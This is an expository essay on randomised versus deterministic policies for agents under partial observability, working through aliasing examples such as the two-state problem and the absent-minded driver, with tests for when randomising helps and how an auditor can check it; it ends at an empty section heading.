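# Randomised policies under partial observability, and how to audit them

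## Hidden states, aliased observations and randomised policies

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions from what it has observed. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same input, while a randomised policy gives each action a probability and the agent makes a new draw at every step. Randomised policies are useful mainly under partial observability, where the agent's sensors reveal only part of its situation and different situations can look the same. Researchers in operations research, control theory and reinforcement learning (the study of how agents can learn to act from rewards) have worked on this problem since the 1960s. Their most common example is robot navigation, and other applications include factory control, oil exploration and transport logistics.

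### States, actions and rewards

The simplest model of acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the environment is in some state *s*. The agent takes an action *a* and receives a number called the reward, *R*(*s*, *a*), and the environment moves to a new state *s′* with probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). Here "state" has the strict sense that Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, take from control theory. The state includes all the information that helps to predict what comes next, so also knowing the path that led to it does not improve the prediction.

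Rewards arrive step by step, so the designer needs a way to add them up. The most common is the discounted return,

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86, and the same reward after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the run ends at the next step. A run, or episode, is one execution of the policy from a start state to its end. Because chance enters a run in several ways, the quantity to maximise is the expected return, the average over all the runs that could occur.

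The other standard measure is the average reward per step, which is the sum of the undiscounted rewards over *T* steps divided by *T*, as *T* grows without limit. The two measures can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy earns nothing for 100 steps and then 1 per step for ever, while another earns 0.5 per step from the start. The first has the higher average reward (1 against 0.5), but with γ = 0.9 its discounted return is about 0.0003, while the second's is 5. Which policy is optimal therefore depends on the measure. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, find the average more natural when the agent cannot see the state, because under mild assumptions it does not depend on the starting state, which such an agent cannot observe directly.

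### Observations and aliasing

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) keeps the states, actions, transitions and rewards of an MDP and adds a set of observations. In state *s*, the agent receives observation *o* with probability *O*(*o* | *s*), and it sees only *o*. An MDP is the special case in which each observation identifies the state.

Sensors can make errors. The office robot in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner, or a T-junction for an L-junction. But even a sensor that works perfectly can't distinguish two places that look the same. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes an agent going from an office to a printer. It is likely to end up in one of two places that both look like "hall", and the way to the printer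 is different from each. This is an example of aliasing, in which two or more states produce the same observation, so the agent cannot tell from the observation which state it is in. If two corridors are identical, a better camera would not help the robot tell them apart, but a number painted on the wall would.

### Kinds of policy

The most general kind of policy uses the full history, that is, every observation and action so far. A memoryless policy uses only the current observation, so it is much smaller. For an agent with three possible observations and two actions, a deterministic memoryless policy is a table with three rows, and only eight such tables exist. By its tenth observation, the same agent could have had any of about 30 million histories, and a full-history policy has to specify what to do after each.

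Finite-memory policies lie in between. The simplest kind keeps only the last few observations, and Murphy notes that this cannot capture long-range dependencies. A recurrent neural network instead carries a summary of the past from step to step, and he reports that such policies are widely used and often work well. Theorists find finite-state controllers, which have a fixed number of internal memory states, easiest to analyse. The distinction between finite memory and none depends partly on how one defines the system's state. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, point out that one can model a finite-memory policy as a memoryless one by adding an external memory to that state. Anyone who calls a system memoryless should therefore say what counts as its input.

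A policy can also be stationary, applying the same rule at every step, or time-dependent, with a separate rule for each step. Time matters most near the end of a run. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that an agent on its last step will generally act very differently from one with many steps left. A time-dependent policy needs a count of the steps elapsed, which Singh and colleagues treat as a form of memory. Below, "memoryless policy" therefore means a stationary one unless the text states otherwise.

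The last distinction is between deterministic and randomised policies. A randomised memoryless policy is a table of probabilities π(*a* | *o*), one for each action under each observation. For example, the robot might go east with probability 0.6 and west with probability 0.4 whenever it sees "hall". Deterministic policies are the special case in which every entry is 0 or 1.

The vocabulary varies between fields. Many writers say "stochastic" for randomised. Game theorists call a policy a "strategy" and a deterministic one "pure". Montúfar and colleagues use "stationary" only for policies that are both fixed over time and memoryless, so a theorem about stationary policies in their sense does not cover an agent with a fixed rule and a long memory.

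### Beliefs, and why an agent may do without them

A belief is a probability distribution over the states. The agent computes it from its history and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. The belief contains all the information in the history about the current state, so an agent that acts on its belief alone can do as well as one that uses its full history.

Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with four cells in a row, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and an agent that runs into the wall at either end stays put. At first the agent gives each of the three identical cells a probability of one third. It moves east and does not see the goal. Had it started in the second cell, it would probably have reached the goal, so that starting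 point is now less likely. The agent's belief about its current position becomes 0.10 for the first cell, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, these probabilities become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent's observation is the same as before, but it now has good reason to turn west.

One reason to build an agent without a belief, despite how much it could gain from one, is the computation involved. Müller and Montúfar cite the standard results that finding the best policy with unlimited memory is PSPACE-complete for a fixed number of steps (among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of computer memory) and undecidable for an unlimited number (no algorithm can solve every case). Approximate methods exist, but the small robots that Montúfar and colleagues have in mind may lack the storage or processing power to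 run even those on board.

The agent may also lack the transition and observation probabilities it needs to compute the belief with Bayes' rule. Singh and colleagues argued in 1994 that methods for estimating the state make strong assumptions, often that the number of states is known in advance, and can need a lot of data. They added that effort spent learning control is wasted until the estimates become accurate. Recurrent networks have since weakened this objection, because they can learn a useful summary of the past without an explicit model. It still applies to cheap hardware and to systems deliberately designed without memory.

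### Where variation comes from

Suppose an auditor runs the same robot twice from the same spot and gets two different outcomes. The policy may have drawn different actions, or chance in the environment may have intervened. For a memoryless policy, the probability of a run of *T* steps (leaving aside any randomness in the rewards) separates the two:

*p*(run) = *p*₀(*s*₀) × ∏ₜ *O*(*o*ₜ | *s*ₜ) π(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ) *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

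Murphy gives the version without *O*, for a fully observed state. The designer sets π and can write it down exactly. The start distribution *p*₀, the sensor probabilities *O* and the transition probabilities *T* belong to the environment, and someone usually has to estimate them.

An observer who sees only the robot's movements can easily confuse a randomised policy with unreliable wheels. If the robot chooses east with probability 0.6 and its wheels carry it the wrong way one time in ten, it moves east with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A robot with perfect wheels that chooses east with probability 0.58 would move east just as often, and so would one that always chooses east but has wheels that carry it the wrong way 42% of the time. To tell these cases apart, the observer needs a record of the actions the robot chose as well as the places it reached.

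Actions can also vary because of unintended nondeterminism in the hardware or software, which the formula does not include. Computers round their arithmetic, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digits of the sum. In the usual double-precision format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A processor that adds many numbers in parallel may not add them in the same order each time, and if two actions have almost equal scores, the discrepancy can change which one is chosen. Even a system whose designers believe it to be deterministic can then give two answers to one input. An auditor can distinguish this from deliberate randomisation by fixing both the observation and the random number. A randomised policy in software is a deterministic function of the two, so if the action still changes, the cause is unintended nondeterminism.

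*Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, the natural variability of a process, from epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. An example of the latter is a car whose mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg. The mass does not vary from run to run and could be found by weighing the car. Similarly, an auditor who does not know a robot's action probabilities can estimate them from repeated runs, but even knowing them exactly would not let the auditor predict the next random choice with certainty.

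During training, engineers often make an agent take occasional random actions so that it tries things it would otherwise neglect. This exploration is unrelated to aliasing, and developers can switch it off when training ends. The randomness used to handle aliasing is part of the finished policy because it earns more reward.

### One draw per step, or one per run

An agent can randomise in two ways. It can draw a new action at every step, which game theorists call a behavioural strategy, or it can choose a deterministic policy at random when the run starts and keep it throughout, which they call a mixed strategy. The two can behave quite differently, but by Kuhn's theorem they are equivalent for a player who never forgets what it has seen and done.

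The equivalence fails for memoryless agents. Suppose such an agent always sees the same observation and has two actions. If it tosses a coin between them at each of ten steps, it can produce 1,024 different sequences. If it instead draws once between its two deterministic memoryless policies, it can produce only two: the first action ten times, or the second ten times. Main and Randour (2022) prove in *Different strokes in randomised strategies* that one-time draws are also strictly less expressive than fresh draws when memory is finite.

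In the look-alike halls, a robot with a one-time draw therefore goes east in both halls for the whole run, or west in both. Its expected return is a weighted average of the returns of those two fixed rules, so it can't exceed the better one. Only a fresh draw lets the robot go east on one visit and west on the next. An observer can infer the rule from the first few choices after a one-time draw and predict the rest of the run, but with fresh draws, later choices remain as uncertain as the first.

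### When randomness is unnecessary

A fully observed problem with finitely many states and actions and no fixed end always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. Remembering the history or randomising cannot improve on it, because a mixture of actions in a known state is never better than the best action in the mixture. If the number of steps is fixed in advance, the best action may change as the end approaches, but the agent still does not need to randomise. A designer whose agent can see the full state can therefore require a deterministic policy, which anyone can check by running it again, without giving up any expected reward.

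Singh and colleagues showed that this guarantee no longer holds when the agent must act on aliased observations with a stationary, memoryless rule. The printer robot may then do better if its designer lets it choose between east and west by coin toss in the hall. An auditor will find that the robot went east on one occasion and west on another after logging the same observation, even though it followed its rule both times. When is the gain worth having, and how could an outsider establish that the robot followed the rule?

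## Why an agent without memory can need to randomise

A memoryless robot with a fixed rule makes the same choice every time it sees "hall". If that choice is wrong in one of the two halls and leaves the robot where it was, the robot will repeat it forever. *State-Free Stochastic Policies*, the part of the 1996 survey that continues the printer example, points out that an agent with some randomness in its actions will not stay stuck. Singh and colleagues had already made the idea precise in 1994 and proved their main results with a two-state problem.

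### The two-state example

The two states, 1a and 1b, produce the same observation. The agent has two actions, A and B. Taking B in 1a or A in 1b gives a reward of *R* and moves the agent to the other state. In either state, the other action gives a reward of −*R* and leaves the agent where it is. With one observation, the only deterministic memoryless policies are always taking A and always taking B.

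With *R* = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, earning 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that always chooses A and starts in 1b earns 1, moves to 1a and then loses 1 at every later step, so its return is 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. If it starts in 1a, it loses 1 at every step and its return is −10. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin at every step is equally likely to gain or lose 1 in either state, so its expected return is 0.

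| Rule | Return from 1a | Return from 1b | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | −10 | −8 | −1 |
| Always B | −8 | −10 | −1 |
| One-time draw between always A and always B | −9 | −9 | −1 |
| Fair coin at every step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B in turn, beginning with A | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Best action for the true state | 10 | 10 | 1 |

As in the look-alike halls, tossing a coin once at the start doesn't help, and the agent raises its return only by tossing again at each step. The alternating agent does much better than the coin-tosser because it makes at most one mistake, on its first move, but it has to remember which action comes next.

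The example also assumes that the agent does not act on its rewards. A forum post that retells it, *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal*, notes that an agent could identify the state if it saw its reward, and suggests imagining that the reward arrives later. Strictly, the agent would also need to know which action earned the reward, because a gain of 1 could come from B in 1a or from A in 1b.

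### Why the best probability is one half

Suppose the agent chooses A with probability *p* at every step. After playing A it is always in 1a, because it either stayed there or has just moved there. After playing B it is always in 1b. From the second step on, it therefore earns *R* when its action differs from the previous one and −*R* when it repeats itself. Two successive draws differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) and agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so the average reward per step is

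*R*[2*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*² − (1 − *p*)²] = −*R*(2*p* − 1)².

A square is never negative, so the average can't exceed 0. It reaches 0 only at *p* = 1/2 and falls to −*R* at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1, the two deterministic policies.

The same formula follows from how much time the agent spends in each state. It is in 1a for a fraction *p* of the steps, with an expected reward of *R*(1 − 2*p*) there, and in 1b for the rest, with an expected reward of *R*(2*p* − 1). An agent that favours A spends most of its time in 1a, where A is the wrong action. Favouring B causes the same problem in 1b, so the best policy is to choose A and B with equal probability.

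The curve is flat near its top, so a slightly wrong probability lowers the reward very little in this problem. With *R* = 1, choosing A with probability 0.6 lowers the reward per step by 0.04, while a probability of 0.9 lowers it by 0.64.

Montúfar and colleagues give a version with *n* states that all look alike and *n* actions. The one action that matches the state gives a reward of 1 and sends the agent to a random state. Every other action gives −1 and leaves the agent where it is. The best stationary policy chooses uniformly among the *n* actions. It is right on one step in *n* on average, so its average reward per step is 2/*n* − 1, which is 0 for two states and −0.8 for ten. A policy that always takes the same action eventually reaches a state where that action is wrong, and then gets −1 on every step. The advantage of randomising is therefore 1 per step with two states, but only 0.2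 with ten.

The even split comes from the symmetry of these examples. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) gives a three-state problem in which the agent again cannot tell the states apart, and the best policy chooses one of its two actions with probability about 0.39.

The discussion under the forum post includes another case, the absent-minded driver. He comes to two identical motorway exits and cannot remember, at either, whether he has already passed one. Suppose taking the first exit is worth 0 to him, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Always leaving earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. If he continues with probability *q* at each exit, his expected payoff is 4*q*(1 − *q*) + *q*², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at *q* = 2/3.

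### What hidden states cost and what randomness recovers

Singh and colleagues first show that confusing just two states can reduce an agent's return by an arbitrarily large amount. In their example, an agent that sees the state earns *R*/(1 − γ). The best deterministic memoryless policy earns at most *R* − γ*R*/(1 − γ), and only from its favourable start. The difference is 2γ*R*/(1 − γ), or 18 with the numbers above, and it grows without limit as *R* grows. The example shows that performance need not decline gradually as more of the state becomes hidden. Engineers at the time generally hoped it would, and often applied algorithms designed for MDPs to problems with hidden states, treating the sensor reading as if it were the state.

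The best randomised policy can also be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one. The coin's return of 0 exceeds the deterministic policy's return by *R*(2γ − 1)/(1 − γ), which is 8 here. This difference is positive only if γ is above one half. Below that, for an agent that starts in its favourable state, the first reward is larger than the discounted total of all the later penalties.

Randomising does not make up for the missing information, so even the best randomised policy can be arbitrarily worse than one that acts on the true state. Here, flipping a coin gives a return of 0, while acting on the true state gives *R*/(1 − γ), or 10. The coin flip's average reward is 0, halfway between the fixed rule's −1 and the 1 earned by acting on the true state.

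A time-dependent policy can beat both kinds of stationary policy. The alternating agent's return is at worst −*R* + γ*R*/(1 − γ), or 8. This is at most 2*R* less than the sighted agent's return, the difference made by one wrong first step. Singh and colleagues left such policies out because they require a memory of the time elapsed and could take too much computation to search through.

"Arbitrarily" in these statements refers to absolute amounts of reward, which depend on the unit the designer chooses. Multiplying every reward by 100 turns a gap of 8 into a gap of 800 without changing what the agent does. The results rule out any general limit on the loss or the gain, but they do not show how large either is in a given application. Singh and colleagues also built their example to make the point, and fixed rules may do better on practical problems. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless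 Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, cite several studies in which randomised memoryless policies did better than fixed ones, but also experiments by Cohen and Parmentier (2023) that cast doubt on how general the advantage is. Van Zuijlen and Antunes think much depends on the structure of the observations.

### The double effect of a policy

In an MDP with discounting, the value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards, and an optimal policy maximises the value of every state at once. Singh and colleagues define the value of an observation as the average value of the states that produce it, weighted by how often each is the true state when the agent sees that observation.

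With these definitions, there may be no stationary policy that maximises the value of every observation at once. Singh and colleagues prove this using an example with four states, three observations and a single decision. Rewards like these can produce the conflict. Under observation 1, action A gives a reward of 100 and leads to state 2a, where the only available action gives −100. Action B gives −100 and leads to state 2b, where the only available action gives 100. States 2a and 2b produce the same observation, and both lead to a third observation and then back to the start, with no further reward.

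With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing A gives observation 1 a value of 36.9 and observation 2 a value of −70.1. Always choosing B reverses both signs. Any change the designer makes that raises one value lowers the other.

The same conflict can arise between states. In another of the paper's examples, the agent is equally likely to end up in either of two states that look alike. A is the right action in one and B in the other, so no single probability of choosing A is best for both.

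A milder form of this occurs in the two-state example. With *R* = 1 and γ = 0.9, the return is highest when the agent chooses A with probability 0.47 if it starts in 1a, and 0.53 if it starts in 1b. A designer who knows where each run will start can raise the return by about 0.03 by slightly favouring the action that is rewarded first.

Singh and colleagues trace the difficulty to the fact that changing a policy changes both the value of each hidden state and how often the agent is in each one when it sees a given observation. In the example with payoffs of 100, a higher probability of A makes observation 2 worse mainly because the agent is then more often in 2a when it sees that observation. This second effect does not occur in an MDP, because each observation identifies a single state.

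The double effect also makes it harder to improve a policy in small steps. After van Zuijlen and Antunes change an agent's rule for one time step, they have to recompute how likely each hidden state is at the later steps before they improve the rule for any of those steps. Otherwise the next change may lower the return.

Randomising also helps in the two-state example because the agent's policy affects how much time it spends in each state. The average reward is the sum, over both states, of the time spent in a state multiplied by the reward earned there. Both factors depend on *p*, which is why the average contains a square. If the environment instead put the agent in 1a 70% of the time whatever it did, the average would be 0.7*R*(1 − 2*p*) + 0.3*R*(2*p* − 1) = 0.4*R*(1 − 2*p*), a straight line that is highest at *p* = 0. Always choosing B would then be best, even though the two states would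 still look the same to the agent. Aliasing alone is therefore not enough to make randomising useful.

### Why the authors prefer average reward

If no policy is best for every observation, the designer needs a single number to compare policies. The designer could weight the value of each observation by the probability of starting there, but Singh and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to the start of a run that never ends. The alternative is to weight each observation by how often the agent sees it. They prove that the result is always the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ, so the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. In the example with payoffs of 100, the agent sees each observation a third of the time. If it always chooses A, the values of the observations are 36.9, −70.1 and 33.2, which add up to zero. The average reward is zero for every policy,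 so the best policy differs between observations only because of when the rewards arrive.

Another advantage of the average is that it can be defined and measured in the same way whether or not the agent can see the state. However, the long-run average must be the same from every starting state. To ensure this, the paper assumes that every state remains reachable under every stationary policy. That isn't quite true of its own example, because an agent that always chooses A never leaves 1a. The paper fixes this by giving the losing action a tiny probability of moving the agent to the other state, which hardly changes the returns. *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, by Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, makes the same assumption and uses the average as the measure for its learning algorithm.

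In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) extend the argument beyond aliasing to any agent with too few parameters to represent every possible policy. Usually, no policy that such an agent can represent is best in every state, so under discounting "the best policy" has no clear meaning until someone chooses how much weight to give each state. They credit Singh and colleagues with the examples.

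But their argument concerns tasks that go on indefinitely, and they accept that total reward over an episode is a good objective for tasks with a natural end. A robot that sets out from the same office each morning and stops at the printer has such a task. Weighting by the start doesn't distort the objective here, and the long-run average would hide a difference that matters. In the two-state example, an agent that alternates actions and one that sees the true state both average 1 per step, although the alternating agent may begin with a mistake.

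### How far the restriction to memoryless policies explains the result

Singh and colleagues call their own definition of an optimal policy "somewhat arbitrary", because the only reason to consider stationary policies alone is to save computation. The alternating agent shows how much reward an agent can lose under this restriction.

An agent that can use its full history does not need to randomise. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) gives a short argument for this. Fixing the seed, the number from which a pseudo-random generator computes all its draws, turns a randomised policy into a deterministic one. A randomised policy is therefore a mixture of deterministic policies, and its expected return is an average of theirs, so at least one of them must do at least as well. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) likewise concludes that an agent which remembers everything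 it has seen and done loses nothing by being deterministic.

This reasoning does not apply to a stationary memoryless agent. Fixing the seed of the coin-tosser yields a list of actions such as A, B, B, A, and an agent can follow a list only if it knows which step it has reached. The deterministic policies in the mixture are therefore outside the class the designer allowed. The memoryless agent uses the same row of its table many times in one run, and it can get different actions from that row only by randomising. If it had a clock, it would have a separate row for each step and use each row at most once. For a run of fixed length, the designer could then put a single action in every row without losing any expected return.

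The recent preference for deterministic policies therefore does not contradict the 1994 result. Van Zuijlen and Antunes consider only deterministic policies, which they find particularly appealing where predictability and safety are essential. But they let the rule change from step to step, so the policies they consider include the alternating agent's.

The calculations above still hold despite this objection. If an agent must act on its current observation alone, by a rule that never changes, randomising can beat every deterministic choice. But the objection does refute the stronger claim that aliasing by itself makes randomising the best response. The need to randomise comes from aliasing combined with a design decision to leave out memory, so an auditor who is told that a system randomises because its sensors are ambiguous can fairly ask why it has no memory.

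Saving computation is a reason to use a memoryless policy, but a limited one. The saving is clearest while the agent runs, because it needs less storage and processing. Finding the best memoryless policy is still NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method for solving every case.

### The comparison with games

Game theorists knew before 1994 that a randomised strategy can be optimal. Singh and colleagues argue that the opponent's unknown action is a kind of hidden state, so players of zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, randomise for the same reason as the aliased agent. Montúfar, Rauh and Ay, in *Uncertainty and Stochasticity of Optimal Policies*, point out that in both settings the reward depends on something the agent cannot observe, and the agent's behaviour influences it. An opponent in repeated rock-paper-scissors learns a fixed strategy and beats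 it, and in the two-state example an agent's preference for A takes it to the state where A loses.

The likeness is limited because, as one participant in the forum discussion notes, an environment responds only to an agent's actions, while another player may examine the algorithm behind them. Keeping the random draws secret therefore matters in a game but not under aliasing. A rock-paper-scissors player who published the draws in advance would lose every round, but the coin-tosser in the two-state example would do as well as before.

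A player in a single round of rock-paper-scissors needs only one random draw, whereas the memoryless agent has to keep drawing.

An agent with a full memory can also have reason to randomise if its designer does not know which of several environments it will face and wants the best guarantee for the worst of them. This resembles the reason to randomise in a game, although there is no opponent. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) gives a case with two possible starting states in which choosing between two actions with equal probability guarantees an expected payoff of 0.75, more than any deterministic policy can guarantee.

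A one-time draw can help here because it spreads the risk across the possible environments. In the two-state example, if each policy is judged by its worse start, always choosing A scores −10 and a one-time draw scores −9. A developer who randomises to protect against the worst case therefore has a different reason from one who randomises because of aliasing, and giving the agent a memory would remove only the second reason.

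## How to tell whether randomisation can help

A designer can often rule out any gain from randomising without calculating any probabilities. Some deterministic policy earns at least as much as the best randomised one if the agent already has all the information its history could give it, if it never gets the same observation twice in a run, or if one action works well enough in every state that looks the same to it. This assumes that the designer only wants to maximise expected return. Other aims can make randomising worthwhile even for an agent that observes the full state.

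### Full observation or full memory

If the agent sees the state, or may use its whole history, a deterministic policy is enough. The proof compares averages. Take any randomised policy and one history *h*, and let *Q*(*h*, *a*) be the expected return if the agent takes action *a* after *h* and follows the policy from then on. The expected return after *h* is

Σₐ π(*a* | *h*) *Q*(*h*, *a*),

which is a weighted average of the values of the single actions. An average never exceeds its largest term, so the designer can give all the probability to the best action without lowering the return. Suppose a robot's history makes it 70% likely to be in the first of two look-alike halls, and that the right direction is worth 10 and the wrong one 2. East, the right direction in the first hall, is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and west is worth 4.4. Choosing east with probability 0.6 is worth 6.32,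 so the robot loses by mixing.

A history gets longer at every step, so it cannot occur twice in one run. The designer can therefore fix the action after a history *h* without changing what the agent does after any other history, and can work backwards from the last step until no action is random. Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* for an agent that sees the state, with the state in place of the history.

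An agent that cannot see the full state may still have no need for its history. Mottes and Brenner (2026), in *Optimal feedback control under stepwise equilibration and partial observation*, study a microscopic particle in a movable trap. A controller takes a noisy measurement of the particle's position, moves the trap and waits for the particle to settle before measuring again. The controller never sees the exact position, but waiting erases the effect of earlier events. The latest measurement, the trap's setting and the number of cycles left therefore contain all the useful information, and a deterministic rule based on them is optimal. The relevant test for a designer is whether anything in the history could improve the agent's estimate of the state, rather than whether the agent can see the state.

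A problem can be fully observed even when its observations are noisy. If a thermometer flickers between 19 and 20 degrees in one room and between 24 and 25 in another, each reading still identifies the room. But an agent that keeps only its last few observations may have dropped one it needed, so its designer has to check further whether randomisation can help.

### Observations that recur within a run

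If a memoryless agent can never receive the same observation twice in one run, randomising gains it nothing, however badly its observations confuse the states. The reason lies in the formula for the probability of a run, which contains one factor π(*a* | *o*) for each step. When observation *o* turns up at most once per run, the probability of any run contains at most one entry from that row of the policy table. The expected return is a sum over runs, weighted by these probabilities. With the other rows held fixed, it therefore has the form

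*c* + Σₐ π(*a* | *o*) *w*ₐ,

where the constant *c* comes from the runs in which *o* never appears. This expression is linear in the row, so it is highest when the action with the largest *w*ₐ has probability 1. The designer can make that change, recompute the weights for the next row and continue until every row contains a single action. The return never falls along the way. Starting from the best randomised policy, the procedure ends at a deterministic one that is just as good.

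A robot that starts in one of two look-alike halls and makes a single choice is a case of this kind. If east is right with probability 0.6, a robot that chooses east with probability *p* succeeds with probability 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p*, which is highest at *p* = 1. If the two halls are equally likely, every value of *p* gives 0.5. The aliasing considerably lowers the robot's chance of success in both cases, and randomising does not recover any of the loss.

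The absent-minded driver, whom Piccione and Rubinstein introduced in 1997, also faces two places that look the same, but he can pass through both on one trip. Keep the earlier payoffs (0 for the first exit, 4 for the second, 1 for driving past both), but suppose for a moment that he can tell the exits apart, and continues with probability *p*₁ at the first and *p*₂ at the second. His expected payoff is

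4*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₁*p*₂ = 4*p*₁ − 3*p*₁*p*₂,

which is linear in each probability taken separately. The best choice is to continue at the first exit and leave at the second, for a payoff of 4. When the exits look the same, one probability *p* has to serve at both, and the payoff becomes 4*p* − 3*p*². The square comes from using the same row of the table twice, and a curve, unlike a straight line, can peak between its ends, as this one does at *p* = 2/3.

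Forgetting is not enough to produce such a curve. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) distinguishes a forgetful agent, which has lost some earlier information, from an absent-minded one, which cannot remember whether it has already made a decision and so applies one decision rule more than once. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) describes a game that shows the difference. A player sees a chance event, L or R, and chooses l or r. She then forgets the event but remembers her choice, and chooses between A and B. If we add a prize for picking A after L and B after R, she can win every time without randomising by choosing l after L and r after R, then using that choice as a reminder.

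*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows that when an agent reuses a row, the expected payoff is a polynomial in the action probabilities, and that maximising any polynomial over such probabilities corresponds to some decision problem of this kind. The payoff curve can therefore have several peaks, so no simple formula gives the gain from randomising based on the number of repetitions alone.

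The same linearity explains why an agent with a clock, which never uses a row twice, does not need to randomise. With discounting, the result extends to infinite runs, because rewards far enough in the future hardly affect the return.

An auditor who checks a log for recurrence should count repeats of the input that the policy acts on. A camera may never deliver exactly the same image twice, but a policy that first reduces each image to "hall" or "office" will receive "hall" many times. The log also shows only how the deployed policy behaved. A randomised robot may see a given hall only once or twice per run because its random choices soon get it out, while a fixed rule would keep it there forever. The condition has to hold for every policy the designer could have chosen, so a log with few repeats does not show that a fixed rule would do as well.

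### Look-alike states that call for different actions

Randomising at an observation may not help, even if the observation recurs many times. Müller and Montúfar show that the expected discounted return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. If the policy varies at only one observation, both polynomials have degree at most the number of states that can produce that observation. When there is just one such state and two actions, the ratio has the form (*a* + *bp*)/(*c* + *dp*), where *p* is the probability of one of the actions. As *p* goes from 0 to 1, this ratio only rises, only falls or stays constant, so its highest value is always reached at *p* = 0 or *p* = 1, where the choice of action is deterministic.

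A robot stands in front of a jammed door. Each push has a 50% chance of opening the door, which earns 1, while waiting does nothing. The robot may see the same door for many steps. If it pushes with probability *p* and γ = 0.9, its expected return is 0.5*p*/(0.1 + 0.45*p*). This return is nonlinear in *p*, but it increases throughout, from 0 at *p* = 0 to 0.91 at *p* = 1, so the robot should always push.

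Randomising can help, then, only if at least two states produce the same observation and no single action works for all of them. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives an exact version of this condition for problems where an action is either valid or invalid. An agent can guarantee a valid action if and only if, for each observation, all the states that produce it share a valid action. If *k* states produce the same observation and have no valid actions in common, a randomised policy can guarantee success with probability at most 1/*k*.

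That figure is a worst-case guarantee and a poor guide to expected return. Suppose three look-alike states occur with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each needs a different action. A uniform draw succeeds a third of the time in every state, but always choosing the action for the most likely state succeeds half the time overall. Heng, who works at Tote AI, also reports an experiment in which a language model had to work out the current setting of a shared parameter after several changes. When the last change was hidden, three different histories fitted the same log, and the model answered between 12 and 17 of 40 tasks correctly, which is close to chance, whether it reasoned for longer or took a majority vote. It solved all 40 when it could see the missing event. The sample is small, but the result matches the linearity argument, which implies that only more information helps with a single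 aliased decision.

A cautious action may also remove the need to randomise, even if it is not the best action in any state. The returns below are for two look-alike states, x and y, when the agent takes the given action once and then follows its current policy.

| Action | Return from x | Return from y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

An agent that mixes all three actions equally gets 5.33 in either state, and one that mixes A and B equally gets 5. Always choosing C gets 6 in both. Montúfar and Rauh (2017) prove in *Geometry of Policy Improvement* that, for discounted returns, if a new choice at an observation does at least as well as the old one in every state compatible with that observation, switching to it permanently does not lower the value of any state. An auditor with a model of the environment can therefore check whether some single action does at least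 as well as the current mixture in all the compatible states. If one does, the randomness at that observation is unnecessary.

Montúfar and colleagues describe a problem that includes a cautious action of this kind. Two states look the same to the agent. One of two risky actions brings a large reward and the other a large penalty, and the state determines which is which. A third action brings a moderate penalty but leads to a state with a certain large reward. An agent that sees the state never takes the third action. Suppose the large rewards and penalties are 10, the moderate penalty is 1, and either risky action ends the round. If the two states are equally likely at the start of each round, any mixture of the risky actions averages 0, while the cautious action earns 10 − 1 = 9.

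The test can rule randomising out, but it can't show that randomising helps. Even if no single action passes, randomising may be useless, as it is for the robot with one choice in one of two halls. The absent-minded driver shows the same limit if his payoffs change. In the original problem, when he continues with probability *p* = 2/3, continuing is better at the first exit (worth 2 against 0) and leaving is better at the second (4 against 1), so neither action passes. If driving past both exits were worth 2 instead of 1, there would still be no action that passed, but his expected payoff would be 4*p* − 2*p*², which rises until *p* = 1, so he should always continue. Recurring observations and conflicting actions together therefore give a designer reason to calculate whether randomising helps, but they don't prove that it does.

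### How much randomness is enough

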